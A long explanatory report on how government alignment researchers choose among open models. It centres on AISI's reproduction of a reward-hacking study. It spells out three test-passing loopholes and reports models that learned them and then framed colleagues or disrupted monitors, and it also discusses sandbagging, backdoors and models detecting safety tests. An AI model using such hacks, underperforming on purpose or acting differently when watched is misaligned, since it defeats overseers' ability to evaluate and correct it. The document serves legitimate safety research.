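# Fully open, Western open-weight and Chinese open-weight models in government alignment research

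## The three classes of model and why government teams need them

Alignment research studies whether AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how their training affects this. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, but not every model is open to experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to study a result from the company Anthropic. The researchers had neither the weights of Anthropic's model Claude nor the details of its training, so they needed a model they could train themselves.

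AISI sits within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes it as a government research organisation. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the US government's main body for testing and evaluating AI. Private companies build and own the leading models, and what a government team may do with them depends largely on the companies' consent. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI through what it calls "voluntary collaborations". In its work with Anthropic, AISI put three Claude models, one of them a pre-release snapshot, through simulated scenarios to look for signs of misalignment. Such tests show how a finished model behaves, but to find out why, a team usually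 has to change the training and see what happens.

### Weights, training stages and model organisms

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and most current systems have billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect its internal calculations and train it further. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send text to the developer's computers and receive text back.

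Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In mid-training, it learns from a smaller, selected body of text, and in post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and to reason. The boundaries vary a little between developers. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes three phases before post-training for Olmo 3, a model family from the American non-profit institute Ai2: general pretraining, mid-training on targeted, high-quality data, and training to handle longer inputs. A base model has been through pretraining, and sometimes mid-training, but not post-training. It continues text fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

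During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can find the stage at which a behaviour first appears, or go back to an early one and train the model differently from there.

Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of data for a particular purpose, and a team's starting model is the one it has before making any changes. Alignment researchers often use fine-tuning to create a model organism, a model deliberately made to show a kind of misbehaviour so that they can study it, much as biologists study disease in mice. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of AISI's research agenda, says the purpose is to test whether alignment methods can train the misbehaviour away. It lists five ways to produce a model organism, which require different kinds of access. Adversarial prompting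 needs only the ability to send text, and some adversarial environments (situations built to draw out the misbehaviour) need little more. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, needs access to the weights. Data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data) and reinforcement learning (letting the model attempt tasks and strengthening whatever earns a reward) need control over training.

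Several kinds of misbehaviour recur in this work. Reward hacking means earning the training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, as when a model makes a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing faulty code. In the Anthropic result that interested AISI, models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. AISI wants organisms that sandbag during reinforcement learning, holding back their best answers so that training cannot change their behaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes all of these harder to study, because the model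 may behave well only during the test.

### What an interface allows and what needs weights

The best count of research that depends on access to model weights comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of more than 260 million scholarly articles for eight families of downloadable models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They took up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, 557 in all, and excluded those that only mentioned or prompted the model. That left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that required access to the weights, or 242 without duplicates. For comparison, they checked about 200 papers that named closed models and found 137 that used one.

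From these papers, the researchers derived eight ways of using a model. Five are impossible without weights: continued pretraining, compressing a model, combining models, measuring how models run on particular hardware, and other modifications to the model itself. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require weights, though some developers offer limited versions through an API. Prompting doesn't require weights. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 used prompting, and the researchers had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned an older OpenAI model through the company's API.

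Fine-tuning appeared in 67% of the papers that needed weights, examination and compression in 27% each, modification in 16%, continued pretraining and combination in about 8% each, and hardware measurement in 1%. These percentages cover only papers selected for needing weights, so they do not measure how much AI research as a whole would stop without weights.

A developer's fine-tuning service gives researchers less control and less information than access to the weights would. In June 2025, OpenAI's service let a researcher choose among eight models and three training methods, upload up to 512 megabytes of data and adjust a few settings. Researchers could not use their own training methods, and the service reported only summary measures of training, not what changed inside the model. OpenAI had also cut the data limit from one gigabyte during the CSET study. Developers withdraw old versions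 of their models, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a version that has been withdrawn.

Still, some useful alignment work is possible within these limits. Miller and colleagues describe one team that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API on a handful of adversarial examples and found that the model became less able to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on more than 50,000 harmless samples also weakened the refusals. The experiment required a capable model with working safeguards and a modest amount of data, but no access to the model's internals. A team in Singapore studied which layers inside Llama-2 and Mistral models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The team found several such layers and edited them to strengthen the defence, which no API would have allowed.

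Most of the model organisms on AISI's agenda resemble the Singapore case more than the GPT-3.5 one, because custom reinforcement learning, steering and searching the weights for a hidden backdoor all require access to the weights. The CSET study does not show whether researchers need more than weights, because none of the eight model families it covered came with open pretraining data. Miller and colleagues chose the families by popularity and benchmark performance. They name OLMo as a model whose documented data would allow closer study of how training shapes behaviour, but leave that to other work. Chinese models are also a small part of the sample, with the two Qwen generations accounting for 17 of the 258 papers.

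### Openness and country

An open-weight model is one whose final weights anyone can download, but whose developer does not publish the training data and the full recipe. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes much the same distinction: open weights let people use and adapt a model, while the additional material lets them reproduce it and investigate where its behaviour came from. "Open source" is a looser term. Miller and colleagues use it for a model with open weights and code, sufficiently documented data and a permissive licence, but do not require checkpoints. Journalists often use it for any model that can be downloaded.

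In practice, government teams choose among fully open models, Western open-weight models and Chinese open-weight models. These classes differ in how much the developer publishes, which determines what experiments are possible, and in the developer's country, which bears on security rules, politics and possibly what the model learned to say. Llama, a Western model, and Qwen, a Chinese one, give researchers much the same kind of access, although debates about "open" and "Chinese" models often conflate access with country.

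The scheme has a gap, because a fully open model can come from anywhere. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced K2 Horizon, six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight), all described as "fully open". Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* repeated the developers' statement that the release included intermediate checkpoints. That month, however, the download pages from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) listed some files as still to come. IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists intermediate checkpoints as released. For the flagship, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* offers the final checkpoint but lists the data, training code and earlier checkpoints as coming later. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* lists even the final 32B weights as not yet released. A researcher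 therefore has to check which files are available for the size she wants instead of relying on the announcement.

Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and Marin, led by Stanford, are also fully open families. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between fully open and open-weight. Nvidia publishes reusable post-training data, which Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the Olmo team, lists among the sources for Olmo's training. But releasing only part of the data does not make a model fully open. Falcon, an older family from the United Arab Emirates that appears in the CSET sample, is open-weight but neither Western nor Chinese.

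A single model can have mixed origins. Ai2 distilled the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 from various open and closed models, meaning it trained them on those models' outputs. In one step, according to Interconnects, the team taught Olmo to prefer answers from a large Qwen3 model over answers from a small one. Anyone can inspect that data, which is the advantage of full openness, but a model with an American developer and published data can still derive partly from a Chinese one. Ai2 also builds directly on Chinese weights. It trained DR Tulu 2, a research assistant released in December 2026, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*.

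### The main families in late 2026

The table gives a recent open release for each family and the date it appeared or was listed in a published comparison. Several of the Chinese and European entries come from a ranking of 4 December 2025 that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, and the GLM and Nemotron entries come from IFM's comparison of September 2026. Developers replace leading models within months, so a row dated 2025 shows a family and its scale, but not necessarily its newest model. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B). For the largest models, the size is the total number of parameters, only a fraction of which are active at any moment.

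| Family | Developer and country | Open release | Sizes | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Ai2, US | Olmo 3 and 3.1 (November and December 2025); Olmicro (November 2026) | 7B and 32B; 0.275B to 2.7B | Weights, data, code, checkpoints |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, US | Pythia (2023) | 0.07B to 12B | Weights, data, code, checkpoints |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI, UAE | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | 0.9B to 375B | Announced as fully open; actual files varied by size in September 2026 |
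| Nemotron | Nvidia, US | Nemotron 3 Ultra (listed September 2026) | 550B | Weights and some training data |
| Llama | Meta, US | Llama 4 (April 2025) | 109B and 400B | Weights |
| Gemma | Google, US | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | 1B to 27B | Weights |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | gpt-oss (August 2025) | 20B and 120B | Weights |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675B | Weights |
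| Qwen | Alibaba, China | Qwen3.5 (in use December 2026) | Includes 4B; the Qwen3 generation ran from 0.6B to 480B | Weights |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (listed December 2025) | 671B | Weights |
| GLM | Z.ai, China | GLM 5.2 (listed September 2026) | 753B | Weights |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI, China | Kimi K2 Thinking (listed December 2025) | 1,000B | Weights |

Olmo has the best-documented claim to full openness. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks each component of a release, lists Olmo's pretraining and fine-tuning data, base and finished model weights, and training code as available. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and announced Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. Ai2's news list shows no larger successor between August and November 2026.

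The newest addition is a much smaller family of five base models, which Ai2 presents in *Introducing Olmicro* with a total of 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer inputs. Ai2 built them as successors to Pythia, which researchers have used since 2023 to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities. Pythia is now a poor stand-in for current systems because its largest model scores at about the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. EleutherAI, the group that made Pythia, used other developers' models, Qwen and gpt-oss, in *Investigating reward hacking*, its study of cheating in coding tasks.

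Meta has become harder to classify. In August 2026 it released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said that it would open the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Can Meta's New AI Model Muse Glimmer Beat Chinese Rivals?* (2026). Neither model carries the Llama name. Qwen had overtaken Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new modified models on the site that month were derived from Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of research use, but Qwen's popularity may help explain why labs that want shared tools and comparable earlier results often use it.

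### What a starting model has to offer

A team choosing from this table first needs a model that it can modify at the right stage of training. To add documents during mid-training, the team needs a base model or, better, a checkpoint from the point where the documents would be added. To plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, it can start from almost any downloadable weights. The model must also be capable of the behaviour being studied, because a team cannot test whether a model would cheat at a programming task that the model cannot attempt.

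The results also have to carry over to the systems that governments worry about, most of which are closed and some of which do not exist yet. This is the hardest condition to check. Golechha and colleagues point out that biologists can compare a laboratory animal with the species they care about, whereas alignment researchers do not know what their target models will look like. They suggest that if a model organism learned to misbehave through training that a real model might plausibly undergo, its internals may resemble the real model's. That assumption is reasonable but so far unproven.

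The last two conditions are mainly legal and institutional. The starting model's licence must let the team publish what it makes, including altered weights, because otherwise nobody can check the finding. The institution must also be willing to hold the model on its own computers, and a state body faces security rules and political questions that a university laboratory may not. Olmo gives deep access, but its largest model has 32 billion parameters. The largest Chinese models are more than twenty times that size, but they come without their training data and may take longer to clear with the security department.

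## What open training data and checkpoints allow

A developer can publish a language model's final weights, its base weights, the checkpoints saved during training, and the training data with the code that processed it. Each of these makes a different experiment possible.

With a model's final weights, researchers can study its internals, fine-tune it or plant a backdoor in it. To find out which behaviors came from pretraining and which the developer added afterwards, they also need the base weights. They can then post-train the base model themselves, leave out a step and see whether a behavior still appears. Some developers withhold the base weights. As the Olmo team notes in its December 2025 technical report, Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B, and OpenAI released gpt-oss only in post-trained form.

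Intermediate checkpoints let researchers find out when a behaviour appeared, or restart training from before that point. With the training data and code, they can check whether the data included a particular text, remove it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Only this retraining experiment can show that something in the developer's own data caused a behaviour, and it is by far the most expensive option.

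### Pythia and the fixed order of data

EleutherAI built Pythia to study how models change during training and did not try to turn it into an assistant. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a deduplicated version. They published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, closely spaced at the start and then one every 1,000 training steps.

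The most useful feature of the design is that models trained on the same version of the Pile get the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. A researcher can find the step at which a model was trained on any passage and compare the checkpoints just before and after it. She can also compare a small model with a large one at a point where both have been trained on exactly the same text, which rules out the data as the reason for any difference.

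Biderman and colleagues used open training data and checkpoints to test whether models memorise passages better when they appear late in training, and found that position made little difference. They also went back to a late checkpoint, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and repeated the rest of the training. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests. The method suits alignment research well because it lets researchers change pretraining data without repeating the whole run.

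Pythia is dated even among small models. *Dolma* (2024), which presents the data behind Ai2's first OLMo models, compares several models of about a billion parameters. Pythia, which was trained on just over a tenth as many tokens as OLMo-1B, scored 44.7 against OLMo-1B's 62.5 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 50.2 against 58.1 on a set of easy science questions. It scored slightly higher than OLMo-1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Pythia's training also ends with pretraining, so researchers can't use it to examine mid-training, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the stage in which reward hacking arises.

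### Olmo 3, stage by stage

With Olmo 3, Ai2 extended this kind of release to the later stages of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes the previous generation, which came with full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 adds models that reason at length before they answer, with the data and checkpoints from the stages that taught them to do so.

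Olmo 3's pretraining data, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 5.9 trillion tokens, which Ai2 selected from a cleaned pool of more than 9 trillion. Most of the mix is web text, while academic PDFs make up 13.6% and code about 7%. Ai2 trained the 7B model on the whole mix but stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion tokens.

Ai2 then mid-trained the model on 100 billion tokens, including higher-quality web pages, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. According to the Olmo team's breakdown, about 14% of these tokens were worked-out reasoning or instructions with responses, some of it written by Chinese models. Many people would associate such material only with post-training. A last stage on longer documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B, raised the amount of text the model can take in from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Ai2 calls the resulting model Olmo 3 Base.

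Ai2 post-trained the base model in three steps, using a second collection of data called Dolci. The model learned to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, then to favour the better of two answers in preference tuning, and then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards mostly for answers that a program can check. This produced Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Olmo 3 Instruct began from the fine-tuned version of Think, a fact that no outsider could have recovered from the final weights. For Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run on the 32B model for another 21 days.

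Because Ai2 published the data and the model for each training stage, a researcher can see which stage changed a behaviour. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the 32B Think model scored 37% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.4% after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 47.6%, and the longer run for version 3.1 raised it to 68.1%. An alignment team could make the same comparison with a test for sandbagging or deception.

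The release also includes RL-Zero, a set of 7B models that Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning from the base model, skipping the two intervening steps. There are versions for mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat and a mixture of these. Researchers can use them to study reinforcement learning without the effects of earlier fine-tuning.

RL-Zero also provided a control experiment. Earlier researchers had found that some open-weight models, including Qwen, improved on mathematics tests even when trained with rewards unrelated to their answers. One explanation is that the models had seen the test questions in earlier training, and almost any reinforcement learning made them recall the answers. Ai2 removed overlaps between its tests and its training data, then rewarded Olmo's answers at random. The scores stayed flat or fell. This is fair evidence that improvements under the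 proper reward did not come from memorised answers. Ai2 could look for the overlaps only because it had the training data.

In another comparison, the Olmo team ran the same reinforcement learning on two early base models with different mid-training. The model whose mid-training included too little worked-out reasoning never learned to write longer solutions or check its own work. What a model learns from rewards therefore depends partly on its earlier training text. Mid-training might also affect how a model interprets its own reward hacking.

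Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for long passages that match a model's answer word for word. It can quickly show that a striking sentence was a quotation. A match does not prove that the passage caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of other pages.

### AISI's reproduction of the reward-hacking study

The most detailed example of a government team using these materials is a March 2026 study by Golechha and colleagues at AISI. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's finding about reward hacking and wider misalignment would hold outside Anthropic. In the original study, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) continued training a pretrained model on documents about reward hacks, then applied reinforcement learning.

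Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3, at 7B and 32B, because Ai2 had published every stage of its training and the checkpoints within each stage, so they could follow the same sequence without pretraining a model themselves. They added gpt-oss, at 20B and 120B, to cover more capable models from a leading company.

The researchers set programming problems from the CodeContests collection, keeping only hard ones that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5% of the time. They left three loopholes in the tests. A model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit the program with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report to read "passed". Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as correct formatting, whether or not the program solved the problem.

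The experiment had two main versions. In the prompted version, the researchers described the loopholes in the model's instructions and told it not to use them. In the document version, they generated about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, such as news articles, research papers and blog posts, and trained each model on them twice, for about 150 million tokens in total. They then briefly instruction-tuned the models on 100,000 examples from Dolci and started reinforcement learning, during which they didn't mention the loopholes. They did two runs for each model.

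The documents taught the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the untrained ones. But before reinforcement learning, the trained models hardly ever used the hacks unless encouraged to.

During reinforcement learning in the prompted version, all four models learned to hack under most settings, although the researchers could not get gpt-oss-120b to do so consistently. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, but neither gpt-oss model did. A configuration mistake produced a third version that combined the documents with the prompts, and all four models learned to hack in that version.

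The team measured misalignment with four of Anthropic's six tests. Two are sets of questions about the model's attitudes, one of which comes from Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment. The other two, as their names suggest, give the model a chance to disrupt monitoring or to frame a colleague. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in the runs for which the team published separate results. The prompted runs shown are those with the most egregious misalignment, so they don't represent all the prompted runs.

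| Version | Model and run | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, no drift penalty | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, drift penalty 0.02 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.3 |
| Prompted | gpt-oss-20b, no drift penalty | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B, no drift penalty | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
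| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 44.0 | 10.1 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 71.0 | 14.8 |
| Both | gpt-oss-20b, run 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
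| Both | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 5.6 |

The drift penalty, which specialists call a KL penalty, discourages large departures from the model's starting behaviour. Each average equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, so it seems to include the two discarded tests as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every average by half, and the highest from 14.8% to 22.2%.

Under either calculation, one test accounts for most of the misalignment in Olmo. The 7B model framed a colleague in 65% of cases in one document run but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the Betley questions. Two runs of the same model with the same documents differed by 26 percentage points on the colleague-framing test. Misalignment rates did not rise on all four tests, as they should have if reward hacking had made Olmo generally malicious.

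The researchers also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model after the document version. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, despite its higher rates, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. gpt-oss-120b became significantly less misaligned in the combined version. Training on the documents raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Some of the effect in Olmo 32B may therefore come from training on documents about hacks rather than from using hacks during reinforcement learning.

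These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original automatic judges, designed with Claude in mind, marked gibberish, confusion and evasive answers from smaller models as misaligned. They replaced the judges with a single stricter one, based on Claude Opus 4.6. They also dropped a test about the model's goals, because many open models answered that they had none, and a test about an offer to steal the model's weights, because most of the models could not read the cipher it used.

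In one new result, models trained with a drift penalty of 0.02 learned to hack while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without the penalty wrote about the hack more often and showed more misalignment. The team suggests that a hack that never appears in the reasoning may be closer to a memorised trick, with less effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. It compared only a couple of pairs of runs and does not claim to have established the cause.

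The researchers offer several explanations for the inconsistent misalignment. Their models may have been too small, as they could not afford to train one with 500 billion parameters or more. With only three hacks to learn, a model could memorise them without acquiring a general habit of seeking reward. Open models may also associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one cheating, so "I did a bad thing" would lead less readily to "I am a bad model". Finally, Anthropic has not published its full training process, so some unknown part of it may matter. The researchers do not establish which explanation is correct, but the one about associations depends partly on the model's training data, which can be inspected for Olmo.

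### Did the study need a fully open model?

Golechha and colleagues say they chose Olmo because it is fully open, but they used that openness much less in their reported experiments than one would expect.

For the document version, they say they started from the end of pretraining and mid-training, but the checkpoints they name are the ones the Olmo team lists as the finished Olmo 3 Base, after the long-document stage. Developers of open-weight models often publish an equivalent base model. The Olmo team's comparison of base models includes Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, and a team could have trained any of these on the 70,000 documents. It could also have used Dolci, which is public, for the instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning needs only weights and enough computing power.

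In the prompted version, AISI started from Olmo Instruct checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning and before preference tuning. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish checkpoints from this stage, but a team could have made its own by fine-tuning a Qwen or Llama base model on Dolci. That would have taken some extra work and produced a less polished model.

Dilution is the step that would have required Olmo's data. MacDiarmid and colleagues mixed their documents with ordinary pretraining text in various proportions, since real training data would have a few documents about hacking scattered among billions of others. AISI prepared to do the same with Olmo's mid-training data, but the document-trained models it put through reinforcement learning had all been trained on the synthetic documents alone. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with adding the documents after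 mid-training rather than during it.

With Olmo, a team can correct both shortcomings. It can take the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, scatter the documents through the 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, and rerun the stage as Ai2 ran it. With a Qwen or Llama base model, the team could mix the documents into some other public text. But that would add an extra stage with unfamiliar data, and nobody outside the company would know how closely it resembled the original training.

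Full openness would also help to explain why gpt-oss failed to learn the hacks when Olmo did learn them. In the document version, the Olmo models had received no post-training before they were trained on the documents, whereas OpenAI had already post-trained gpt-oss. The difference could therefore come from gpt-oss's post-training, its original data or its design. Ai2's checkpoints allow a direct test, because researchers can train a post-trained Olmo model on the same documents. If that model also fails to learn the hacks, post-training is the likely reason.

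Other reward-hacking research has not needed open training data. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 types of exploit that were not in the fine-tuning data. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. The experiment tested how a model behaves after a known change, and the model's earlier training data matters little for that question.

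AISI's results, then, needed base weights and control over training, and the Olmo results on their own could have come from an open-weight model. The argument for full openness rests on the more realistic experiment, which the team has not yet run, and on whether others can check it. AISI has been fairly open about its own work, releasing its altered models, documents, coding environments and training settings. It did not release its training code, which depends on internal systems, but it provides instructions for repeating the work with standard public tools.

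### Experiments on pretraining itself

Training a finished base model on more documents shows what effects extra text can have, but researchers have to change the original text and pretrain again to learn what effects it had. Two recent studies did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford asked whether a model would be safer if it never learned dangerous material. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, first flagging documents with a list of suspicious terms and then running a classifier on the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. They then pretrained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with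 filtered data and some with unfiltered.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, and a model with a search engine would be in much the same position.

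*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, applies the same approach to behaviour. The researchers tested whether models trained on writing about AI systems that deceive or turn on people, which is common on the internet, learn to behave the same way. They pretrained models on data with varying amounts of discussion of AI, and in some cases added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions noticeably more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

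This is directly relevant to AISI's suspicion that open models do not connect cheating with wrongdoing. If stories about AI can shift a model's behaviour by 36 percentage points, the amount of text that condemns reward hacking might well affect how a model generalises from its own reward hacking. The evidence is still indirect, because Tice and colleagues measured which action a model chose in written scenarios, not what it did after reinforcement learning in an environment where it could cheat.

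Neither study started from Olmo or any other released model. The researchers needed a public collection of text, working training code and enough computing power to run the comparison several times. A fully open release supplies the text and code, even to a team that doesn't use the weights. Computing power remains a serious obstacle. The Olmo team estimates that producing Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, excluding the research that led up to it. A 6.9B model trained on 550 billion tokens needs roughly 2% of the computation used to pretrain the 32B model, which is why controlled studies of pretraining use models of that size.

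### The limits of knowing the data

The published pretraining mix for Olmo 3 contains 3.87 billion documents, too many for anyone to read. Ai2 used automatic classifiers to sort the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and adjusted the proportions. A researcher who wants to know how often the documents describe AI systems as deceitful has to build her own classifier, and the accuracy of her answer will depend on how well it works.

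Searching for exact text is more reliable, but it can also fail. The first version of Ai2's tool for removing test questions from the mid-training data missed a well-known reading test because of a processing error. The published data also leaves a small uncertainty, because the Olmo team describes its training mixes as reconstructions in which a document appears if at least one of its tokens entered training. Finding a document there therefore does not prove that the model was trained on all of it.

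Even a perfect search of the training data would not show how a text affected the model. Ai2 found a complete leak of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, in its mid-training data. The model trained on the leaked problems did worse on the test than a model trained on cleaned data. Marin's developers, who also built a fully open model, had seen the same result and attributed it to the leaked problems being in a different format from the test. A leak of DROP, a reading test, did raise the score, a difference no one would have predicted from inspecting the data alone.

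Ai2 had more success when it changed the data and trained again. In one trial, the training data included the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's in chats, and the model's score on GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02, so the conversational layout had not caused the drop. The model had started to produce the markers in its answers, and the grading program could no longer read those answers. A behaviour such as framing a colleague is much harder to trace than a stray marker, but researchers can use the same method. They can form a guess from the data, train two models that differ only in that respect, and compare them.

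Such comparisons are affordable mainly with small models. Ai2 used models of just 30 million parameters to help choose the proportions of its pretraining data. These were good enough to predict how well a larger model would learn a given kind of text. Models this small would be no use for studying reward hacking in CodeContests, because they cannot write the programs.

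## Whether the model is capable enough to show the behaviour

The usual argument for experimenting on the strongest available model is that subtle misbehaviour, like cheating at a programming test, takes abilities that weak models lack. To game a safety test, a model has to notice the test, work out what the testers hope to see and behave that way until the test ends, perhaps without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If weak models cannot do this, a team that finds no deception in one may have learned only that the model could not manage it, and a treatment that works on a clumsy deceiver may fail on a skilled one.

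### Which behaviours need ability

The best support for the premise about ability comes from work on evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues measured how well 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, separate test prompts from ordinary use. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals. The separation followed a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor changes the measure by a predictable factor. The result at 70 billion parameters matches an earlier paper, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which found the same distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and whose probes classified current safety tests as tests.

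A probe shows that the model holds the information, but the model may not use it. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, came closer to measuring use. It ran several models through a version of Anthropic's misalignment test and counted how often they recognised the scenario and adjusted their responses. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, Kimi K2.6 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it often recognised that the scenario was fictional, and Neo Research attributed its low score to weaker reasoning. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since CAISI later measured V4 Pro within about a point of GLM's next version on two science tests. Training probably matters too.

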